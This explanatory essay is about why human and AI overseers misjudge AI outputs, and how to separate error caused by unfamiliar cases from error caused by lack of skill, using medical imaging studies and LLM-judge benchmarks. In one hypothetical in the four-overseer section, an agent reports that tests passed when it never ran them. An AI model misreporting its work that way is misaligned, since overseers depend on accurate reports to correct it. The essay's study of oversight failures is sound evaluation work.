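# Separating lack of skill from unfamiliarity in the errors of human and AI overseers

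## What overseers do and the two ways they go wrong

An overseer is a person or an AI model that judges the work of an AI system. The work may be an answer to a question, a piece of code, or the full record of a program operating someone's desktop for an hour. The verdict may be a pass or fail, a score, or a choice between candidates. Developers use these verdicts to train a system, test it before release and monitor it afterwards.

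Companies pay annotators to rate or compare outputs by written guidelines, and they hire doctors, lawyers or programmers when an ordinary annotator could not tell good work from bad. Human review is slow and expensive. Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) built *AgentHorizon*, a test for judges, from screen recordings, and a contractor spent 212.5 hours checking 850 items, an average of 15 minutes each. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) cites the high cost of human evaluation as the reason so many researchers now use models in place of human reviewers. One such model is the reward model, which developers train on records of human preferences to rate new outputs. Another is the LLM judge, a language model that receives another system's output, usually with instructions on what to look for, and returns a verdict or score. The survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), *From Generation to Judgment*, covers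 judges that assess one output at a time and judges that compare several.

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists model comparisons, rewards for reinforcement learning and the filtering of machine-made training data among the uses of these verdicts. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) adds capability assessments and decisions about releasing a model. If the overseer is wrong, the system learns the wrong thing or is released with a fault that nobody recorded.

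### The radiologist and the new machine

A radiologist who has read scans from one make of machine for years will misread some scans when the hospital replaces it with one whose images have a different contrast and show tissue that the old images hid. The radiologist is as skilled as before but unfamiliar with the new images. A colleague who cannot read this type of scan at all may make just as many mistakes, but from a lack of skill that a few weeks of practice would not fix.

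The example of the unfamiliar machine comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025), which points out that people may have to judge AI outputs that are both too hard for them and unlike anything they have judged before. The paper calls this "weak and misaligned supervision" and imitates it with small models that label kinds of data they weren't trained on. "Misaligned" here refers to the data, not to bad intentions.

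A problem similar to the first doctor's occurred across New South Wales around 2009, when the state's breast-screening programme moved from film to digital images. Farber, Houssami and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.7 million screens in *The impact of the BreastScreen NSW transition from film to digital mammography*. After allowing for existing trends, they found that false positives (women called back for tests who turned out not to have cancer) rose at the switch by about 7 per 1,000 screens, from around 50. The rate then fell by about 3 per 1,000 each year until it returned to its earlier level. Farber and colleagues think the radiologists may have been seeing structures that were less visible on film, and they mention the need for a period of learning after each change of technology. Programme records cannot rule out some other change at the same time, but a sudden rise followed by a slow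 return is the pattern we would expect from unfamiliarity.

The parallel case among AI overseers is a judge of short answers that developers use to assess long transcripts of agents. Agents are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps by clicking, typing and calling other software. *LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested four language-model judges on pairs of responses, with background text of increasing length. Below 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), most of the judges did well, and one came close to 100% on questions about a single document. At 4,000 tokens, all four fell below 50%, no better than chance. The long texts were documents and constructed reasoning problems, so the results are only indirect evidence about judging agent transcripts.

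Agent transcripts can contain errors that are hard to catch and that don't occur in short written answers. In one of the recordings that Lù and colleagues collected, the instruction demands a logo with a triangle. At some point in the 115 steps, the agent produces a pentagon instead, then does the recolouring and exporting exactly as requested. *BabelJudge* (2026) describes judges that overlook a wrong value passed to a software tool, another mistake that a short written answer can't contain. A judge that misses the pentagon may be incapable of spotting it or may never have had to look for such an error, and its wrong verdict is the same in both cases.

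### What practice removes and what it leaves

Errors from lack of skill and errors from unfamiliarity look alike, so it is useful to define them by what fixes them. A familiarised overseer is one who has had a stated amount of practice on cases from the deployment distribution, with feedback on which verdicts were right. The deployment distribution is the mix of cases the overseer actually has to judge, including which system produced them. A person practises by working through cases, while a language model can get the equivalent from further training or from corrected examples in its instructions. Distribution mismatch is the part of the original error that disappears after this practice, and the capability gap is the part that remains, minus any error explained by faults in the reference standard. The reference standard is the best available verdict, such as that of an expert panel, against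 which the overseer is counted right or wrong.

*Prostate MRI learning curves* (Stegarescu, Burian and colleagues, 2025) comes close to running this procedure on people. Fourteen trainees, ten in radiology and four in urology, who had never interpreted a prostate MRI scan each read 200 of them and learned after every scan whether their reading was correct. Over the first 50 cases, agreement with the experts on whether a scan showed a suspicious lesion rose by 24 percentage points among the radiology trainees and 30 among the urology trainees. It levelled off after 69 to 75 cases and ended at 77% and 81% respectively. On the definitions above, the rise measures mismatch. The remaining disagreement, 19 to 23%, is an upper limit on the capability gap, because the experts themselves disagreed on 19% of the scans before settling on the reference readings.

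These trainees could not read such scans at all on the first day, but they learned most of what they lacked within 75 cases. Ignorance at the start is therefore weak evidence of a capability gap.

The line between capability gap and mismatch depends on how much practice is allowed. The same trainees also graded the image quality of each scan. Their agreement with the experts on that task did not improve between case 50 and case 150, then rose by about 19 points over the last 50 cases. Anyone who had stopped the study at case 150 would have attributed those 19 points to a lack of skill. If ten years of practice were allowed, medical school would count as practice and nearly every gap would become mismatch. A capability gap therefore means little unless it is reported with the amount of practice allowed, such as "after 75 cases with feedback". A sensible amount is one the organisation could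 pay for.

A lack of specialist knowledge can count as either unfamiliarity or lack of skill. Stegarescu and colleagues found no significant effect of experience with other kinds of scan on lesion readings, though the radiology trainees had a median of 2.7 years of it and the urology trainees had none. Practice on 75 cases was enough to teach whatever the task required. *Low-Dose Abdominal CT for Evaluating Suspected Appendicitis* describes a study by Yang and colleagues with the opposite result. In that study, 229 radiologists and residents who were new to a noisier, low-radiation type of scan worked through 30 cases with direct feedback and showed no notable learning. Their performance depended instead on their years of clinical experience and their earlier experience with appendix scans at any dose. More practice might have helped some of the less experienced readers, since 30 cases is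 few and the senior readers were already good. With only 30 cases of practice, however, the knowledge that separated strong readers from weak ones was part of the capability gap.

### Wrong verdicts with other causes

Some errors come from neither a lack of skill nor unfamiliarity. An annotator who is careless or short of time makes mistakes on familiar cases too, and gets many of them right on a second, slower look. Time limits can also cause errors that look like a lack of skill. *Evaluating the effectiveness of abbreviated breast MRI (abMRI) interpretation training* (Jones, Marshall and colleagues, 2022) reports that readers new to the scans took a median of 115 seconds over each one, compared with 86 for experienced readers. A 90-second limit would have cut into the newcomers' work far more and led them to make extra errors.

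Unclear or badly aimed instructions can do the same to a model. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, simulated a customer-support desk and planted single faults in correct runs, such as a refund issued without the required eligibility check. Many of the faults left the final reply to the customer unchanged. One mid-sized language model, shown only the request and the reply, could not tell these faulty runs from clean ones. When the model saw every step but still had to answer a question about the reply, it flagged faulty runs 69 percentage points more often than the clean runs they came from. When it was told to check each step, the difference was 100 points. The model had no practice in between. Someone who had tried only the first arrangement might have looked for a stronger model, when the same one could find the faults once it had the evidence and a better question.

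The third cause is an unreliable reference standard. Lù and colleagues had people record themselves carrying out written instructions, which should have produced correct examples. But reviewers had unresolved doubts about 327 of the 850 recordings, so the team dropped those recordings. If they had been kept as examples of success, a judge that rightly rejected some of them would have been marked wrong.

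### Counting wrong verdicts

Overseers can pass bad work or reject good work, and a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these errors. The true acceptance rate is the share of good outputs that the overseer passes, and the false acceptance rate is the share of bad outputs that it passes. Subtracting the second from the first gives the Youden index, which Youden introduced in 1950 for medical tests (*The Dutch Draw*, 2022). An overseer with an index of 1 passes all good work and no bad work. An overseer with an index of 0 passes good and bad work equally often, so its verdicts give no information about quality.

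| Judge | Good outputs passed | Bad outputs passed | True acceptance rate | False acceptance rate | Youden index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, opening screenshots with tools (Lù and colleagues) | 163 of 227 | 30 of 301 | 72% | 10% | 0.62 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, given the whole recording at once (Lù and colleagues) | 213 of 227 | 116 of 301 | 94% | 39% | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, checking support-desk runs step by step (Mohammadi) | 0 of 100 | 3 of 300 | 0% | 1% | −0.01 |

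The counts in the first two rows are calculated from published percentages, in which a missing or garbled verdict counts as wrong. The last row shows why both rates are necessary. That judge caught 99% of the planted faults, but it also flagged every clean run.

Plain accuracy has another defect, which is that it changes with the share of bad cases. On the test set of Lù and colleagues, where 43% of the items are good, GPT-5.5 is right 82% of the time and Qwen 75%. Suppose the agents improve until 90% of their runs are good, and both judges keep the same two rates. GPT-5.5's accuracy drops to 74% and Qwen's rises to 91%. Someone who tracked only accuracy would conclude that GPT-5.5 was doing worse because the cases were new, although neither judge had changed. The Youden index does not change with the share of bad cases, and Collot and colleagues recommend it, or an equivalent rescaling of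 it, partly for that reason. They also show that the difference a judge measures between two systems is the true difference multiplied by the judge's index, so GPT-5.5 would measure a 10-point gap in success rate as about 6 points.

The index can fall when cases are harder or stranger, and it should be able to. If it falls between the test and deployment, the overseer has become worse at telling good work from bad on the cases it now meets.

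### Two kinds of spending

For the breast MRI readers, passing a scan means calling a breast free of cancer. The counts that Jones and colleagues report give the experienced readers a Youden index of 0.78 and the newcomers, who had one day of training with 29 practice scans, an index of 0.65. A screening service that wants to close this gap of 0.13 can give the newcomers more practice or give the scans to other people. Practice looks promising, since the share of healthy breasts that the newcomers correctly cleared rose from 81% to 83% during the test itself, without feedback, but how much more they would improve with practice is unknown.

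AI developers face the same choice, and the two repairs need different resources. Repairing a mismatch takes cases from deployment, reference verdicts for them, and the time or computing power to learn from them. Repairing a capability gap takes a more capable overseer, or tools and assistance that make the present one more capable. A bigger model may not fix a judge that fails on long inputs. On the long-input test used by Tang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) averaged 27.0%. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, averaged 37.8%, about the same as the 37.5% expected from random choice. Training the small model on long cases, which took at most 36 hours on eight graphics processors, raised its average to 40.5%. That beat the much larger model but was only three points above chance, so most of the error remained after this amount of training.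 More long cases, the same training for a stronger model, or a tool that finds the relevant passage might each help, but a developer who knows only the final score can't tell which to try.

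## Deciding what counts as an error when experts disagree

We can ask whether practice would remove an overseer's error only once we know the verdict was wrong, and that depends on the reference standard. For code, the standard may come from running tests, but for medical advice or a reply to someone in distress, it usually comes from experts, who often disagree.

### A perfect overseer that scores 90%

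Suppose a panel labels 1,000 outputs as good or bad and gets 100 wrong. An overseer that judges all 1,000 correctly will disagree with the panel on those 100, so an audit that uses the panel's labels will put its accuracy at 90%. A team that believed this figure might pay for practice or for a stronger model, although neither could make the overseer's judgments of these outputs more accurate.

The measured acceptance rates can be further from their true values than the measured accuracy is. The table shows results for the same perfect overseer, measured against a panel that mislabels 10% of good outputs and 10% of bad ones.

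| Outputs that are really bad | Measured accuracy | Measured true acceptance rate | Measured false acceptance rate | Measured Youden index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 of 1,000 | 90% | 90% | 10% | 0.80 |
| 100 of 1,000 | 90% | 99% | 50% | 0.49 |

When only 100 outputs are bad, the panel labels 180 as bad, of which 90 are bad and 90 are good. The overseer rightly passes those 90 good outputs, so in the audit it appears to have missed half of the bad work. With a faulty reference standard, even the Youden index depends on the share of bad cases.

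Most overseers also make errors of their own. On pass-or-fail verdicts, an overseer matches the panel when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, and the overseer is right with probability *a* and the panel with probability *r*, the measured accuracy is

*m* = *ar* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*).

An overseer that is right 95% of the time therefore scores 86% against a panel that is right 90% of the time. A team that knows the panel's accuracy, *r*, can calculate the overseer's true accuracy, *a*, from its measured score, *m*, using *a* = (*m* + *r* − 1) / (2*r* − 1). To estimate *r*, the team can have a random sample of the panel's labels reviewed more carefully, such as by senior experts with more time.

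But the overseer's errors are often not independent of the panel's. An overseer trained on the panel's labels may have learned the panel's mistakes. One that copied them all would score 100%, ten points more than a perfect overseer, while being right 90% of the time. Rechecking only the cases where the overseer and panel disagree makes things worse, because it can never reveal an error they share. The review also has to include some cases where they agree.

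### Three psychiatrists and one rubric

All of this assumes that each case has a right answer. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) argue that cases in mental health may not have one. They had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 replies that four language models wrote to invented users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis or ADHD. The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scoring rubric and practising on examples. Each then separately scored every reply, without knowing which model had written it, from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including correctness, empathy and the severity of potential harm.

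The three psychiatrists' scores barely agreed. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies, rather than from differences between raters or random error. It was 0.27 for all factors together and between 0.09 and 0.30 for each factor alone, below the common minimum of 0.40. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised it only to between 0.22 and 0.56. The ICC may be low partly because the replies were about equally good, which would leave little real difference to detect.

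Jafari and colleagues measured disagreement on each topic as the mean absolute deviation, which is how far the scores lie, on average, from the raters' mean. Disagreement was highest for replies that might reinforce hallucinations (0.602), support suicidal ideation (0.598), support self-harm (0.566) or collude with delusions (0.564). The other six topics ranged from 0.461 (ADHD) to 0.495 (hopelessness). The paper's summary describes suicide and self-harm as the most disputed category, but raters disagreed about as much over hallucinations as over suicide. The gap between suicide and ADHD was 0.137 points on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.024 to 0.256), so it is probably real but not large.

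Jafari and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the raters' different but coherent clinical philosophies. In interviews after the rating, rater A described looking first for anything that could hurt someone. Rater B cared most about whether a reply would lead the person to seek help, and rater C about whether it suited the user's culture and circumstances. The clearest evidence is in the scores for "boundaries", meaning how plainly a reply states the limits of an AI. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, including 163 of the 170 that A gave a 4. C explained that a high mark required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

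Carelessness can't explain these scores, because nobody makes the same slip 332 times. The claim about philosophies is harder to establish, because with one rater for each philosophy, the design can't separate a school of thought from one person's habits. The interviews also came after the scores they were meant to explain. The harm scores are confusing too, because the paper describes 5 as the best score on every factor but treats rater C's averages of 4.73 and 4.78 on the two harm factors as a sign that C saw the most harm. If 5 is best, C saw the least harm and wasn't consistently strict.

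### How LLM judges compare with the experts

How poor it is for an LLM judge to agree with experts 64% of the time depends on how often the experts agree with each other. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to choose the better of two replies to each of 25 questions in their field. GPT-4 judged the same pairs. The dietitians agreed with each other 75% of the time and with GPT-4 64% of the time. For the psychologists, the figures were 72% and 60%. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement with the experts by four percentage points in each field. Four points is one question in 25, so neither this gain nor the gap between the two agreement rates is precise.

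The written explanations suggest two reasons why GPT-4 differed from the experts. The experts objected to misleading claims about nutrients and to a reply that gave someone a probable diagnosis based on a few vague symptoms. GPT-4 often overlooked such problems, which looks like a lack of knowledge. It also tended to judge the more detailed reply clearer, while the experts wanted a short reply that a client could absorb. Defining "clear" in the instructions might have resolved this second difference.

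GPT-4 is now an old model. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) makes a newer comparison on five clinical tasks, using physicians' scores of open-ended answers. The table gives the result for the best of three proprietary models on each task, alongside the earlier results. Scoring methods differ between tasks, so only figures within a row are comparable.

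| Task | Experts with each other | LLM judge with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Dietetics (Szymanski and colleagues) | 75% | 64% (GPT-4) |
| Mental health (Szymanski and colleagues) | 72% | 60% (GPT-4) |
| Diagnosis, published case conferences (Buckley and colleagues) | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
| NEJM Healer cases (Buckley and colleagues) | 77% | 82% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Emergency department cases (Buckley and colleagues) | 88% | 91% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
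| Landmark diagnostic cases (Buckley and colleagues) | 67% | 68% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Decisions on treatment (Buckley and colleagues) | 95% | 84% (Claude Opus 4.6) |

The best of the three model judges reached the physicians' level on three of five tasks, but choosing the best judge after seeing the results overstates the models' performance. On the landmark cases, which have a 19-point rubric, the other two models agreed with the physicians only 28% and 30% of the time, even though all three had the published rubric.

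Buckley and colleagues then trained a much smaller model on 2 to 46 physician-scored cases per task. Its agreement with the physicians rose by 4 to 15 points and reached the physicians' own level on three tasks. Practice removed a good part of its original disagreement, so that part counts as distribution mismatch. But higher agreement with a panel means better judgement only to the extent that the panel is right, because training on a panel's scores teaches the model the panel's habits along with its knowledge. When the trained model later gave full marks to a doubtful diagnosis, Buckley and colleagues suggested that it might have picked up leniency from the physicians who scored its training cases.

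A judge's score may depend on which experts it is compared with. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, checked the same 82,500 decisions by each judge against two groups of physicians, one mostly residents and the other mostly senior doctors. The score runs from 0 to 1 and weighs "criterion met" and "criterion not met" equally. GPT-5.1 scored 0.779 against the residents' group and 0.738 against the senior group. A small open model scored 0.782 and 0.771, so it was level with GPT-5.1 against the residents' group and clearly ahead against the senior one. Agreement also varies between criteria, which is why *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends validating a judge separately on each criterion.

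### Sorting the disagreements

Experts can disagree because of slips, gaps in knowledge, unclear instructions or real differences in the criteria they apply. Each cause needs a different fix to the reference standard, and a team can tell the causes apart with a few checks on a sample of disputed cases.

The easiest check is re-rating, in which the same person judges some of the same cases again a few weeks later without seeing the earlier verdicts. If slips are random and equally common in all raters, two people will differ through slips about as often as one person differs from their own earlier verdict. Suppose a psychiatrist reverses 8% of verdicts on a second reading but differs from a colleague on 25%. Slips then explain no more than about 8 of the 25 percentage points. If the two rates are close, a second look or a majority of several votes will fix most of the labels. The reversed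 cases are worth reading too, because a rater may waver when a case is truly borderline. In Jafari and colleagues' study, each psychiatrist rated each reply only once, so nobody knows how much of the psychiatrists' disagreement on factors other than boundaries re-rating would have removed.

Researchers can run the same test on LLM judges in minutes. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) measured how inconsistent such judges are with themselves across several text-generation tasks. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) reran one judge twice on 90 items and got the same label 97% and 93% of the time. A judge this consistent makes few random slips, but it can still repeat the same mistake.

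The remaining disputes go to adjudication, where each rater writes down the reasons for their verdict, reads the other's reasons and votes again in private. If one of them changes sides because of a fact that both can check, such as a guideline or an allergen in a recipe, the dispute came from a gap in knowledge and the panel can correct the label. Experts are particularly at risk of such gaps when they judge outside their own speciality. If a rater changes sides without citing a new fact, they may be deferring to a colleague, and the case should stay on the disputed list.

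Jafari and colleagues are sceptical of adjudication. They argue that their psychiatrists had already calibrated together and that longer discussion might produce conformity instead of better judgement. Adjudication also presupposes that there is a correct answer. Having the experts vote again in private after discussion reduces the pressure to conform. Discussion is also useful when there is no correct answer, because if both sides accept all the facts and still disagree, a gap in knowledge can be ruled out as the cause.

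The team next checks whether the instructions caused the disagreement by rewriting the criterion as questions with checkable answers and having the raters apply it to new cases. For the boundaries factor, the questions could be whether the reply says it comes from an AI and not a professional, and whether it recommends professional help. Raters A and C would probably give the same answers to both. They would still disagree about whether a reply without the reminder should pass, but whoever deploys the chatbot can decide that and write it into the rubric. If agreement rises after the rewrite, the problem was in the old instructions, and the team needs to redo the labels made under them.

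Mao blames the instructions for an especially bad case of disagreement. Two human annotators labelled whether later astronomy papers had answered, partly addressed, posed or ignored each of 90 research questions. They chose the same label only a little over 40% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing by the largest possible improvement over chance. Chance would give about 30% agreement here, so kappa was 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement. Two recent models from different companies reached 0.60 with each other but only 0.21 with the professional annotation team. A developer who had compared the models only with each other would have thought the labels fairly reliable.

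Mao concludes that the label scheme was at fault, not the judges. That is plausible, but the second human annotator was a non-expert who had worked on one of the systems under test, so a gap in knowledge could explain some of the disagreement. Adjudication with stated reasons would have helped to separate the two explanations. There is more direct evidence that the model judge relied partly on what the label names suggested. When Mao replaced the names with neutral codes and left the definitions unchanged, the judge's agreement with its own earlier verdicts fell to a kappa of 0.57, compared with 0.91 or more on reruns with no changes.

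If experts disagree because they hold different standards, their disagreements should follow their schools of thought. To check this, a team needs several raters from each school who state their approach before seeing any cases, so that it can compare agreement within schools with agreement across them. If safety-first psychiatrists agree with each other on 85% of new cases but with culturally oriented colleagues on only 60%, more training on the rubric is unlikely to help. The team can instead keep a separate reference label for each school and report the overseer's accuracy against each, or choose one school's label and explain why. Jafari and colleagues suggest, for example, that a crisis hotline could give more weight to experts whose philosophy matches its work. If agreement is no higher within schools than across them, the philosophies don't explain the disagreement, even if raters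 say in interviews that they do.

Nobody has yet run this check on the psychiatrists' ratings, and results from a larger dataset give some reason for caution. In HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots, 186 physicians judged whether answers met written criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) attributes only 2.4% of the variation in those verdicts to some physicians being stricter than others overall, 15.8% to the criterion in question, and the remaining 81.8% to neither. Consistently strict raters like C therefore seem to matter little on that panel. The 81.8% could still include slips and differences between schools of thought that disagree only on certain kinds of case.

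### When several verdicts are defensible

Sometimes a single rater would accept more than one verdict on the same item if given the option. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. It can come from missing context, since "nice work, genius" is friendly between some people and an insult between others. It can also come from an incomplete definition, for instance if the instructions don't say whether mocking a politician counts as toxic. A form that allows only one answer hides the rater's doubt, and a majority vote then turns the raters' answers into a single "gold" label.

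This can lead a team to choose the wrong judge. Imagine 100 comments, of which 60 are clearly harmless, 10 are clearly toxic and 30 are toxic on one fair reading but not on another. Human raters who must pick one label give the 30 the benefit of the doubt, so their gold label is "harmless". Both judges get the 60 harmless comments right. Judge A passes all 30 ambiguous comments but misses 5 of the 10 toxic ones. Judge B flags all 40. Against the gold labels, A scores 95% and B scores 70%, yet B's errors are all defensible, unlike A's. If the platform wants to hide anything that is toxic on some fair reading, B is right on all 100 comments and A on only 65.

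A platform that wants to hide only clear cases should still pick A. With the gold labels, that choice depended for everyone on how some annotators happened to resolve their doubts. More annotators would not help. If 70% of them answer "harmless", 70% may be sure of it, or all of them may find both answers reasonable and 70% happened to choose that one. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't distinguish such possibilities unless the instructions specify what to do when several answers fit.

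Guerdan and colleagues then compared judges on 11 rating tasks. On the toxicity task, the judge that ranked seventh of eight under the usual method ranked first once the comparison allowed for several defensible answers. In the published version, which used nine commercial models, they report that the usual method picked judges that performed up to 31% worse than those picked by their own method. These figures rest partly on simulation. The datasets held only forced choices from humans, so the researchers had to assume how often a person who chose one answer would also have accepted the other. They tried a range of rates, and the usual method did worse as the rate rose.

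One of their remedies is to include a "maybe" option in the rubric, with a rule for when to use it. Where that is impractical, raters can mark every verdict they would accept, and an overseer's verdict counts as an error only if it is outside that set. For a dataset that already has forced choices, the experiments found that collecting both a forced choice and a set of acceptable verdicts on about 100 items was enough to estimate the rest almost as well as full data.

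### Whether disagreement sets a ceiling

When experts disagree, the ceiling on a judge's agreement with them can be well above the rate at which they agree with each other. On HealthBench, physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, usually with two of them judging each case. If every case had exactly two, a physician would agree with a colleague 77.5% of the time. A judge that matched every unanimous verdict would also match one of the two physicians on each split case, whatever it answered, so its ceiling when scored against a physician picked at random would be about 89%. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement statistics, cites a similar warning by Richie and colleagues against treating human agreement as a hard limit for machines.

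A judge can therefore be better than a typical expert, at least by the experts' own standard. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a test of this that needs at least three human annotators and 50 to 100 examples. The test estimates how often the model's answer is at least as close to the group's answers as a randomly chosen member's answer is. On nine of ten datasets, at least one model did well enough to justify using it in place of a human annotator. The test can't reveal an error that the whole group shares.

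It is less clear whether anyone can raise the ceiling. Borgohain and Mariathas call it "largely structural", because the type of case, the medical speciality and the wording of the criteria explained little of the disagreement. But they also found that the odds of a dispute were 2.5 times as high when the user's question lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, and no higher than usual when the medicine itself was uncertain. This favours better test design, because a test's author can supply missing context but not missing medical knowledge. Still, missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

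Detailed rubrics seem to produce high agreement. *MedRealMM* (2026), a test built from Chinese online consultations, has a separate list of criteria for each case. Three LLM judges gave average scores within 3% of each other and agreed with a panel of physicians about as well as they agreed among themselves. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), a judge and trained annotators gave the same verdict on 95% of 3,864 rubric items, although all the items came from one model's replies. Neither result shows that experts would agree on the rubric, because whoever wrote it had already decided what a good answer must contain. Two psychiatrists could give the same marks using a list and still disagree about what should be on it.

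Better rubrics and adjudication can thus remove disagreement about facts and wording. The remaining disputes are mostly about which standard to apply, and someone has to make that choice openly. It would be wrong to count these disputes as an overseer's lack of skill, but deleting them limits what the accuracy figure covers. Before drawing most of the sample for *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), researchers removed the cases on which physicians had tied, so the judges' accuracy there applies only to cases that had a majority. An audit can keep both groups, reporting accuracy on the settled cases and, for the disputed ones, the share of verdicts that at least some of the experts would defend.

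## Splitting the error rate into its parts

Once a team has a set of cases with verdicts it trusts, it can try to estimate how much of an overseer's error comes from unfamiliarity and how much from a lack of skill. The obvious method is to subtract the error rate on familiar cases from the error rate in deployment and call the difference distribution mismatch.

Suppose a language model judges a coding agent's runs. It learned the job on runs from the agent's current version, and it gets 12% of those wrong. The company then upgrades the agent, and the judge gets 30% of the new version's runs wrong. The team attributes the 18-point difference to the mismatch, so it expects practice on the new runs to bring the error back down to about 12%. The table gives hypothetical figures for what practice might actually achieve.

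| Kind of run | Share of old runs | Share of new runs | Error on old runs | Error on new runs | Error on new runs after practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 80% | 20% | 7% | 11% | 7% |
| Long | 20% | 30% | 32% | 36% | 32% |
| Several agents together | 0% | 50% | – | 34% | 22% |
| All runs | 100% | 100% | 12% | 30% | 22% |

Practice removes only 8 points of the 18-point rise in the error rate. It undoes the whole rise on short and long runs and removes about a third of the errors on runs with several agents. The other 10 points remain because the new work is harder. Short runs, which the judge handles well, made up four-fifths of the old runs but only a fifth of the new ones.

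A judge's error rate can also shift when the share of bad work changes, even if the judge hasn't changed. Comparing the two acceptance rates separately avoids that problem but doesn't help with the harder cases.

The accuracy of the subtraction depends on the comparison set. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets on which models face real changes of setting, such as a new hospital or country, calls measuring the resulting drop in performance "crucial but subtle". It chooses the familiar comparison set case by case, because practical constraints often rule out the preferred one.

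Subtraction can also understate mismatch. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, had language-model judges choose between a right and a wrong answer to olympiad-style maths questions. Some judges trained on answers from older, weaker models and others on answers from newer, stronger ones. Subtraction measures mismatch as the accuracy the first group lost when it moved from old answers to new ones. Retraining on new answers then raised accuracy on the new answers, and that gain directly measures how much practice can help.

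These two figures needn't match. By arithmetic, the gain from retraining equals the loss found by subtraction, plus the retrained judge's advantage on new answers over old ones, plus the change retraining makes to its score on old answers. For judges that learned by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs, both added terms were positive. Retraining therefore recovered more than subtraction would have predicted, partly because the retrained judges found the new answers easier than the old ones.

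### The same cases, four overseers

A better design keeps the cases fixed and changes the overseer. The version below is a sketch based on an ordinary two-by-two experiment, not an established protocol, and its error rates are hypothetical. The team collects verdicts on a random sample of deployment cases from four overseers: the present one, the present one after a stated amount of practice on other deployment cases, a more skilled one without that practice, and the more skilled one after the same practice.

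| | Without practice | After practice | Removed by practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present overseer | 30% | 22% | 8 points |
| More skilled overseer | 10% | 5% | 5 points |
| Removed by skill | 20 points | 17 points | |

Practice and extra skill together remove 25 points from the error rate. If practice comes first, it removes 8 points and the extra skill removes the other 17, so the mismatch accounts for 8 points and the capability gap for 17. If the extra skill comes first, it removes 20 points and practice removes the other 5.

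The order of the repairs matters because their effects overlap. Suppose the new agent sometimes writes that all tests passed when it never ran them. A judge with practice has learned to distrust that sentence, and a more skilled judge without practice reads the log and notices that the tests are missing. Either repair alone catches the bad run, so the catch is counted toward whichever repair comes first. The size of this overlap is the interaction. Practice removes 8 points from the present overseer's error rate and 5 from the skilled overseer's, so the interaction is 3 points.

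The definition of mismatch puts practice first, which suits a team that intends to keep its overseer and is deciding whether to train it. A team that has already ordered a stronger model should expect practice to be worth 5 points. If somebody needs a single figure without choosing an order, the usual answer is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among its participants. It averages each participant's contribution over all the orders in which they could join. With two repairs there are two orders:

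mismatch = ½ × (8 + 5) = 6.5 points

capability gap = ½ × (17 + 20) = 18.5 points

The parts again add up to 25. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) uses the same average to divide a change in a model's performance among several changes in its data, also because the contribution of each one depends on which others came before it. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) instead changes the inputs first and the outcomes last at the top level of its method. It compares the method to the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which economists use to explain income gaps between groups.

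The Shapley value divides the improvement fairly between the repairs, but its 6.5 points for practice is an average. A team will see an improvement of 8 or 5 points, depending on which overseer practises. The four error rates are therefore worth publishing along with any split. The number of error rates to measure grows quickly with the number of repairs. Adding a third repair, such as a search tool, means eight arrangements and six orders.

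The last 5 points of error remain after both repairs. Some may come from cases too hard even for the skilled overseer. Those errors would belong to the capability gap, which could then be as large as 22 points. The rest come from faults in the reference standard, which also make the 8- and 17-point figures too low. If the panel is right 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent of the overseers', correcting for them raises those figures to 8.9 and 18.9.

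A newer model chosen as the more skilled overseer may have seen similar runs during its training. Its 10% error rate would then reflect familiarity as well as skill, and the design would overestimate the effect of skill. An overseer that is better on average may also be worse at catching the errors that matter most. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, gave seven LLM judges pairs of answers in which one contained a planted error. On the items that at least one judge got wrong, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 89.7% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 80.5%. But when the planted error was a missing qualification, Sonnet's accuracy was 59.2%, about 11 points below Haiku's. A team that replaced Haiku with Sonnet to catch such omissions would have caught fewer of them. This kind of profile shows which kinds of error a judge makes, but a team would still have to try practice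 to find out whether it removes them.

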